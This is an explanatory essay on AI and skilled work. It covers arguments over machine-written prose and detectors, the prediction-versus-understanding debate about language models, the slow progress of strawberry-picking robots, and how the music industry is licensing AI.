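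John Warner, who taught writing for many years, thinks machine-written prose is a mistake. In *The Worst Use Case for Generative AI is Writing*, Warner (2026) argues that writing, unlike generating text, is a human act of communication. He quotes Ethan Mollick, who wrote a book on working with A.I. and takes a more favorable view. Mollick is also tired of machine-written posts, which he calls "meaning-shaped attention vampires", but he has A.I. check everything he writes and play the part of different readers. He considers it a fantastic tool for good writers and thinks it can help people who struggle to get their ideas across. Warner replies that writers should develop their own sense of an audience.

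A blind test can't refute Warner, because his claim is about what writing is for. His practical warning is easier to check. He points to Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about A.I. in which The New York Times found A.I.-fabricated quotations. Seabrook had noticed in 2019 that GPT-2 did not separate fact from fiction, and this weakness matters more in reported nonfiction than in the literary excerpts used in the blind tests.

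D. Graham Burnett, a Princeton historian who also writes for The New Yorker, says chatbots have an extraordinary command of language. In *Style Wars*, Burnett (2026) reports that Princeton's faculty voted this year to supervise exams, ending a long tradition under the university's 133-year-old honor code. He calls the AI detector Pangram a game changer because it can sometimes spot a single machine-written sentence in a human paragraph. He may well be right about essays from ordinary chatbots, but Pangram missed nearly all of the texts from fine-tuned models in the 2025 experiment. Unless it has improved a great deal since, a publisher worried about a careful imitation of a known author has less reason to trust it than a teacher does.

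On 20 August 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a deal with Condé Nast, The New Yorker's owner, to display material from The New Yorker, Vogue, Wired and other Condé Nast titles in ChatGPT and in SearchGPT, its prototype search engine. Axios' *OpenAI strikes search deal with Condé Nast* (2024) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms. TheWrap's *Condé Nast Partners With OpenAI to Let ChatGPT Surface Work* reported that Condé Nast's chief executive, Roger Lynch, told staff that revenue from the multiyear agreement would help protect and pay for its journalism. The Decoder's *OpenAI partners with Condé Nast to add content to ChatGPT and SearchGPT* noted that it was unclear whether OpenAI would also train models on the material.

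The difference between displaying an article and training on it matters to a staff writer because a search engine that shows an article can send readers to it, while a model trained on the archive might write a substitute. American copyright protects an author's expression but not a style, so a writer who objects to an imitation that reuses none of their expression has to object to the copying done to train the model. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who include the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, argue that fine-tuning a model on one author's books to imitate that author should not count as fair use, because the results compete with the books.

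Thirteen authors sued Meta, and Judge Chhabria ruled for the company but accepted that large numbers of machine-written books could harm the market for human ones. He expected famous authors with loyal readers to suffer least. The blind tests give some reason to doubt this, since readers liked imitations of very distinctive authors, but choosing between two free excerpts is very different from buying a book.

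### Prediction and understanding

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Seabrook that if a machine like GPT-2 had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, "that would be the equivalent of understanding". His remark started an argument that continued after later models replaced GPT-2.

Marcus argued in The Gradient that equating prediction with understanding is fundamentally misguided. People understand plenty of words they did not predict, and Shakespeare's audience could follow a comparison to a summer's day without expecting it. Understanding a passage means interpreting it, which includes keeping track of objects and events. GPT-2 was bad at keeping track. When Marcus put two trophies on a table and added another, it gave the total as five. It counted 24 cookies on four plates that held one each. It continued "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent"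 with "English", and in different attempts it gave the language of a man from Delphi as Greek, Latin or Coptic Arabic. Its accuracy was about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had introduced in December 2019.

Sutskever's claim depends on what "perfectly" means. No program can give every next word a probability of 1, because writers have real choices. The best it can do is match its own probabilities, q, to the true ones, p. Its average penalty per word has two parts:

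−Σ p(w) ln q(w) = −Σ p(w) ln p(w) + Σ p(w) ln (p(w) / q(w))

The first term on the right is the unpredictability of the language itself, which no model can remove. The second is the model's error, which is zero only when q equals p. The program would then have to continue the trophy sentence with "three" about as reliably as people do. GPT-2's mistakes show that it was far from this limit, so they don't refute a claim about what would happen at that limit.

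Marcus's objection is more persuasive for real models, all of which fall short of the limit. Suppose one word in 10,000 depends on counting objects correctly, and a model gives the right word a probability of 0.01 when it should be 0.99. This adds about 4.6 to the penalty for that word but less than 0.0005 to the average penalty over all words. A model could therefore have a very low average penalty and still be unable to count.

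Whether larger models would learn such things anyway was an empirical question. According to Simanaitis, Seabrook had reported that neural networks might match the brain's raw processing capacity within five years if computing power kept growing at the same rate. In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes people's surprise when this increase did not bring the diminishing returns they had expected.

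In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and gave them to an advanced version of GPT-3. *My Bet* reports that it got between five and seven right, including the trophies and the cookies. Alexander also defended one of the apparent failures. Both models continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", and he pointed out that Americans rarely tell one another they speak fluent English. "Spanish" may be the better prediction of what a person would write, even though "English" is the better answer to a question about someone from New Jersey. His defense therefore also supports Marcus's distinction between prediction and interpretation.

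In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the models had improved but saw "zero qualitative change". He also relayed a good objection from his collaborator Ernest Davis. Alexander had retested only the questions that the older models got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the newer one had started getting wrong. If a model answers each question correctly at random half the time, an identical copy retested on its failures will get about half of them right. Davis gave the newer model the full set of questions that he and Marcus had used to test GPT-3 and found a more modest improvement, with some backsliding.

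In his second reply, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander suggested that the human ability to model the world may itself come from predicting patterns, though he put the odds at about even. He tested a five-year-old on Marcus's questions. The child got 73% right, against 63% for GPT-3, and Alexander doubted that the child lacked an essential faculty that adults have. Marcus had offered to bet that he and Davis could find many reasoning failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed, but he gave a 66% chance that some model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning before 2030.

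*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4, released in 2023, answered all 15 questions from Alexander's first post. Commenters there objected that the questions had been online for years and were probably in the training data. One commenter reworded a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is reassuring, though the sample is very small.

By then ChatGPT had brought the argument to a much wider public. In The New Yorker, Jaron Lanier compared language models to Wikipedia combined with statistics, and Ted Chiang compared them to a blurry copy of the web. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, reply that Wikipedia can't translate a text or diagnose a patient. They replaced most of the meaningful words in several passages with random nonsense and asked models to recover the originals. One passage was a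 sports item that ESPN had posted the same day, so it could not have been in the training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that a player who had "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" had made 88 receptions for 884 yards, but it got both teams wrong and misread seven years of mediocrity as steady growth.

The result shows that such models have learned how words and situations fit together well enough to reconstruct the outline of an unfamiliar story, which makes it hard to describe them as stores of old sentences. The wrong details are closer to what Marcus complained about, since they are plausible but untrue.

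Mathematics is a harder test, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line and reject one that is fluent but wrong. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. By 2026 mathematicians were using language models to settle questions that had been open for decades. Marcus wrote in 2020 that GPT-2's failures were a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Systems descended from the approach he criticized can now do mathematics far harder than simple counting.

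This does not prove Sutskever right, because current models learn from more than next-word prediction. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for a correct solution even if its words were not the most likely ones, and they give models tools such as calculators and proof checkers. Lean, a proof checker, works by explicit logical rules, and in 2022 Marcus had made an exception for language models joined to symbolic systems broadly like it. But a proof checker can only reject bad steps, and the model still has to find good ones. To learn how much of this ability comes from prediction, researchers would have to test an equally large model on the same problems, trained only to predict text and working without tools or a mathematician's guidance.

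## Seabrook on strawberry-picking robots and A.I. in the music business

Language models have improved much faster than the strawberry-picking robot in Seabrook's "The Age of Robot Farmers", published in April 2019, six months before "The Next Word". That article followed a Florida grower who was trying to build the robot. Seabrook comes from a farming family, and his 2025 book *The Spinach King* is about its company. "The Next Scene", in the issue of 5 February 2024, covered Lucian Grainge, the head of Universal Music Group, and the company's A.I. experiments with YouTube. Both subjects raise the question that worried Seabrook as a writer, whether a machine can take over a skill that people are paid for.

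### Why strawberries are hard to pick

The grower was Gary Wishnatzki, the owner of Wish Farms. He and the robotics expert Bob Pitzer founded Harvest CROO Robotics in 2013, according to Wish Farms. Pitzer said in Michigan Public's *Robots Are Trying To Pick Strawberries* (2018) that "it's really hard to match what humans can do."

NextDraft's *Strawberry Fields Endeavor* quotes Seabrook's description of how people pick strawberries. Only some of the berries on a plant are ripe, so pickers feel through the leaves for the ripe ones. They catch the stem in the webbing of their fingers, cup the fruit and twist the wrist, which keeps the berry from bruising around its green cap. Seabrook compared the motion to popping a can of beer from a six-pack.

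A robot has trouble with nearly every step of picking strawberries. Fei, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Learning to Pick* that the berries grow in clusters tangled with leaves and stems, and that a picker often has to push soft obstacles gently aside to reach the stem. Stavros Vougioukas, an engineer interviewed by UC Davis, considers hidden fruit the greatest challenge after speed. If the cameras can't see 30% of the berries, the robot will leave them on the plant.

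Harvest CROO's prototype looked like a pontoon boat on wheels, according to The Counter's *Strawberry farmers*, an article from early 2019. It straddled several rows of plants, and its 16 arms lifted the leaves, photographed the berries and plucked the red ones with a plastic clamp. Seabrook wrote that the machine could "cup the berries and pivot", as a human wrist does. To make the berries easier to recognize, the company reduced the scene to black plastic sheeting, green leaves and red fruit, and it had spent five years collecting pictures of berries. Its chief executive, Paul Bissett, said the machine could already recognize a ripe strawberry but could not yet get one into a package as gently as a person does.

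The machine was also slow. At its fastest it moved three inches per second, or about 3.4 miles in a 20-hour shift. The company expected it to do the work of 30 pickers anyway, because it had many arms and could work through the night.

### The growers' reasons and the pickers' jobs

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Digital Future of Strawberries*, which summarizes Seabrook's article, reports that stricter immigration laws had helped make migrant labor more expensive and less certain. California's strawberry farms depended on 55,000 farmworkers, and the state's minimum wage was due to reach $15 an hour by 2022. According to Wish Farms' *CROO Automatic Harvester Making Progress*, Wishnatzki said companies representing 70% of the American strawberry industry supported the project.

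Lucky Westwood of California Giant, a berry company that invested in the machine, told The Counter that it would fill gaps on land that was too costly to harvest by hand. Wishnatzki's figures suggest a much larger effect. He thought each machine could replace 25 to 30 workers, and that Florida and California together would need about 2,500 machines. That comes to 62,500 to 75,000 workers, more than California's entire strawberry workforce.

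Seabrook was more cautious. MIT Sloan Management Review reports his view that, judging by other industries, many manual jobs would need people for the foreseeable future. But *Why Do Visions of Farming's Future Never Involve Farmers?* (2019), an essay excerpted on the blog The Westerner, quotes his article as forecasting that "the future of fruit-and-vegetable farming is automation". The essay links such forecasts to a century of efforts to grow more food with fewer farmers. It grants that these efforts basically worked and that displaced farmers found other jobs, but argues that they moved growers further from the people who eat their food.

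The complaint in the essay's title fits Harvest CROO poorly, since a strawberry grower co-founded the company and other growers paid for much of its work. It applies better to the pickers, who stood to lose the wages that growers would save if the machine succeeded.

### What became of Harvest CROO

In 2019 Wishnatzki expected the machine to start earning money by the end of that year and to be proven in all strawberry districts by 2021. The company did not announce that it had matched human pickers until 30 April 2025, the date of *Harvest CROO demonstrates automated strawberry harvesting* (2025). The Packer's *Harvest CROO touts commercially viable automated strawberry harvesting* covered the same news release, which attributed the progress to A.I. and faster chips. The article quotes praise from a former John Deere executive who had watched a trial, but gives no figures for speed, bruising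 or missed fruit.

Other evidence suggests that the announcement did not quickly lead to widespread use. Later in 2025, AgFunderNews' *DailyRobotics enters strawberry harvesting race* listed Harvest CROO among strawberry-robot companies and said most were still running trials. That October, the growers' association Western Growers reported in *Our Next Move in Automation* (2025) that "effectively" zero percent of the harvest of fruit, vegetables and similar crops was automated. In 2021, it had set a goal of automating half of all farm labor on these crops within ten years.

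Ohlemeier (2026), in *Wish Farms and Clarifresh Transform Berry Quality Control with AI*, reports that Wishnatzki's farm company has since adopted A.I. software to detect defects in berries. This only requires looking at the fruit, the part of the picking job that Bissett described in 2019 as largely solved.

Harvest CROO's rivals have struggled too. In 2022 the start-up Tortuga said its robots were close to picking as many berries as people, with 95% accuracy, and a grower paying for the work backed up the claim. But human crews still followed the robots to pick what they had missed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California’s strawberry fields may not be forever. Could robots help?* (2022). Tortuga now belongs to Oishii, which focuses on fruit grown in greenhouses or on raised tables. Another company, advanced.farm, reported in its *2021 Annual Santa Maria Strawberry Field Day* (2021)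 that its machines had picked more than 100,000 pounds of strawberries. It later developed an apple harvester, then ran out of money and laid off its team before the 2025 season, according to Good Fruit Grower's *Citing funding shortfall, advanced.farm shuts down work on apple harvester*.

### How well robots pick now

Researchers have tried several ways to deal with leaves that hide the fruit. One team added fans that blow the leaves aside. In outdoor trials, the fans raised the share of ripe fruit picked from 58% to 74%, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). *HarvestPoint-ACT* (2026) describes a program that keeps aiming at a fruit's last known position after a leaf has blocked the camera. A robot using it detached 88.5% of fruits that were mostly visible and 76% of those that were mostly hidden, but the hidden ones took about twice as long. In these tests the fruits hung from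 magnets, so the rates may be different in a real field.

Speed is just as serious a problem. A robot in *Vision-Based Early Fault Diagnosis and Self-Recovery for Strawberry Harvesting Robots* (2026) can detect when a berry has slipped from its grip and end the attempt early, which saves about four seconds. The robot in *A Strawberry Harvesting Tool with Minimal Footprint* (2025) cuts the stem and sears the wound to keep the berry from losing water. The figures for human pickers below come from that paper and from ASME's *Strawberry Picking Using AI Vision, Silicone Fingers, and a Fan*.

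| Picker | Seconds per berry |
|---|---|
| Person at top speed | 1.2 |
| Person at an ordinary pace | 5 to 6 |
| Stem-cutting robot, indoors | 5.6 |
| Slip-detecting robot | 10.8 |
| Robot with fans, outdoors | 20 |

A robot need not match the fastest person if it works longer hours. *A Strawberry Harvesting Tool with Minimal Footprint* assumes that a person can keep up the top speed for no more than four hours, while a robot can work for 20. A robot that takes six seconds per berry would then break even:

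4 × 3,600 / 1.2 = 20 × 3,600 / 6 = 12,000 berries a day

This favors the robot, because it assumes that the person picks nothing for the rest of the day and that the robot never fails. The same paper puts the average success rate of existing systems at about 66%. At that rate, the robot would pick about 7,900 berries if a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one.

Commercial claims also depend on which human picker the robot is compared with. The Israeli start-up DailyRobotics told AgFunderNews in late 2025 that its two-armed robot picked 30 kilograms an hour, two to three times as fast as a person, and bruised about 4% of the fruit. If a berry weighs 20 grams, the robot picks one every 2.4 seconds. That would be more than twice as fast as someone who takes five or six seconds per berry, but only half as fast as someone who takes 1.2. The company planned to send its first robots to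 a California customer in April 2026.

*Why Agricultural Robots Struggle to Pick Strawberries* (Dorn, October 2026) describes a visit by the video maker Tom Scott to an English farm that grows fruit for jam. Robots there treat the plants with ultraviolet light to protect them from disease, but picking robots still can't match people at finding ripe fruit and harvesting it quickly without damage. Robots and people divide the work the same way in the United States. AgFunderNews' *TRIC Robotics scales to 1,500 strawberry acres with 15-robot fleet* describes machines there that apply ultraviolet light at night. These robots don't have to grasp anything, and they stay out of the pickers' way.

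Training data may explain part of the contrast between robots and language models. Language models learn from text that people have already written, but there is no archive of billions of recorded wrist movements for robots. Fei and colleagues trained their robot on demonstrations, which required a person to guide the arm by remote control.

Money is another obstacle. Venture capital fell from $53 billion in 2021 to about $10 billion in 2025, according to Western Growers' *One Small Trip to Yuma, One Small Step Forward* (2026). Western Growers now wants growers to finance a lettuce harvester themselves. It had seen encouraging field demonstrations with broccoli, celery and lettuce by September 2026, but it warned in *Automated Harvesting* (2026) that showing a machine can do a task is "only the beginning".

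### More guest workers

American farms have dealt with the labor shortage mainly by bringing in more workers. The H-2A program lets farms hire foreigners for temporary jobs if they can't find enough Americans. Castillo's *H-2A Program Usage Continues to Accelerate* reports that the government certified 317,619 of these jobs in fiscal year 2021 and 398,258 in fiscal year 2025. In the first nine months of fiscal year 2026 it certified 349,867, about 10% more than in the same months a year earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *H-2A Temporary Agricultural Program* (2026). These figures cover all kinds of farm work and count approved jobs, not workers who arrived. Still, they suggest that farms are not moving toward harvesting without people. Domestic applicants filled 182 of the nearly 415,000 positions that farms advertised in fiscal year 2025, or about one in 2,300.

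Federal policy has both encouraged and discouraged automation. Immigration raids have removed workers, which gives growers more reason to automate. But a rule that took effect in October 2025 made guest workers cheaper by cutting their required hourly rate in California from $19.97 to $13.45 for unskilled work, according to a blog post, Legal Ruralism's *The robots are coming to the Salad Bowl* (2026). The United Farm Workers union sued over the rule. Western Growers put the full cost of a guest worker in California, including housing, travel and food, at $28 to $30 an hour in January 2026. At $29, a $300,000 picking machine costs as much as 10,300 hours of labor, or roughly five years of one person's full-time work, before any repairs. A machine that replaces only one or two people is therefore hard to justify.

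The Legal Ruralism post also cites an estimate that strawberry robots could eliminate nearly 30,000 farmworker jobs in California. An organizer in Salinas, where a nonprofit farm helps start-ups test such machines, supported retraining but warned that "not every displaced worker will become a robot mechanic." The robots' slow progress has given these workers more time, but it won't protect them if a machine eventually works.

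### Universal Music and licensing

Universal was in a much stronger position than the pickers because it owned recordings that A.I. companies wanted. It could charge companies to use them and sue those that used them without permission. Tatiana Cirisano of the research firm Midia, whose clients include Universal and Spotify, explained the reasoning behind licensing in *Should fans be able to alter the music they love using AI?*, a June 2026 broadcast of the radio program On Point. In her view, the industry learned from the file-sharing service Napster that selling people a way to do what they want works better than trying to stop them.

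Suno, which became available in December 2023, writes and performs a song from a short description. According to the Music Business Journal, its underlying model predicts sound where a language model predicts text. Suno's founders did not disclose what music they had trained it on. In 2024 Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno and its competitor Udio for copyright infringement, arguing that machine-made songs could flood the market and crowd out the recordings the programs had learned from.

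The labels later accused Suno and Udio of "stream ripping", or bypassing a streaming service's protections to download its files. The accusation matters because of a lawsuit that a group of authors brought against Anthropic. The judge accepted training on legally obtained books as fair use, but Anthropic had also used pirated copies, and it settled for $1.5 billion in September 2025. The labels maintained that training on their music was not fair use even if the companies had obtained it legally.

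By October 2025 the labels were seeking payment for past use of their music and deals to license it to both companies, and Universal had reached an agreement with Udio. Licensing a music generator is harder than licensing a streaming service, which can count how often people play each song. A generated song may draw a little on each of thousands of recordings, and nobody has an easy way to divide the payment among them.

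Musicians had already objected to being replaced. In 2024 more than 200 of them, including Billie Eilish and Stevie Wonder, signed an open letter in which they accepted A.I.'s creative potential but warned that irresponsible use would dilute artists' royalties. So far the dilution looks small. The streaming service Deezer found that A.I. produced 20% of the music uploaded each day, but only 1% of streams were of this music. If a service divides royalties in proportion to streams, machine-made songs would receive about 1% of them.

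Two acts offer some evidence on whether listeners will keep listening to machine-made music. The Velvet Sundown, a supposed rock band, had 1.4 million monthly listeners on Spotify at one point in 2025, but only 200,000 by October, after its creators had admitted using A.I. The novelty may simply have worn off. Xania Monet, a singer whom the poet Talisha Jones created with Suno, drew more than a million monthly listeners and got a $3 million record deal. Jones brings her own lyrical ideas to the songs, so Monet's success is weak evidence of how a fully automatic act would do.

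In May 2026 Spotify announced that Universal had licensed it to let paying subscribers make A.I. covers and remixes of songs with a tool sold as an add-on. Everyone on Spotify will be able to hear the results. Only the music of artists who opt in will be available, and both the artist and the songwriter are to receive a share of the money. In a Midia survey, 79% of 16-to-19-year-olds were interested in at least one way of altering songs, most often changing the speed. Midia did not ask whether people wanted to hear other people's remixes. Cirisano suspected that people would be drawn more to making remixes than to hearing them, which would make the tool less of a rival to professional musicians than Suno is.

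Damon Krukowski, a musician who works on A.I. and streaming for a musicians' labor group, told On Point that the largest companies had made these decisions without consulting musicians. He doubted that opting in would be a real choice. Streaming brings in 84% of American recorded-music revenue, so a professional can't afford to leave it, and he expected similar pressure to opt in. The comparison is imperfect because an artist who refuses remixes can presumably still stream the original songs. It would be much stronger if Spotify promoted participating artists over others.

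Consent is also complicated for artists who want to take part. Cirisano pointed out that a single hit may have five songwriters and two producers, some signed to other companies, and that all would have to agree. Krukowski's other concern was payment. Spotify pays the labels and other rights holders rather than the performers, so a performer's share of any remix money may depend on a contract signed long before the tool existed.
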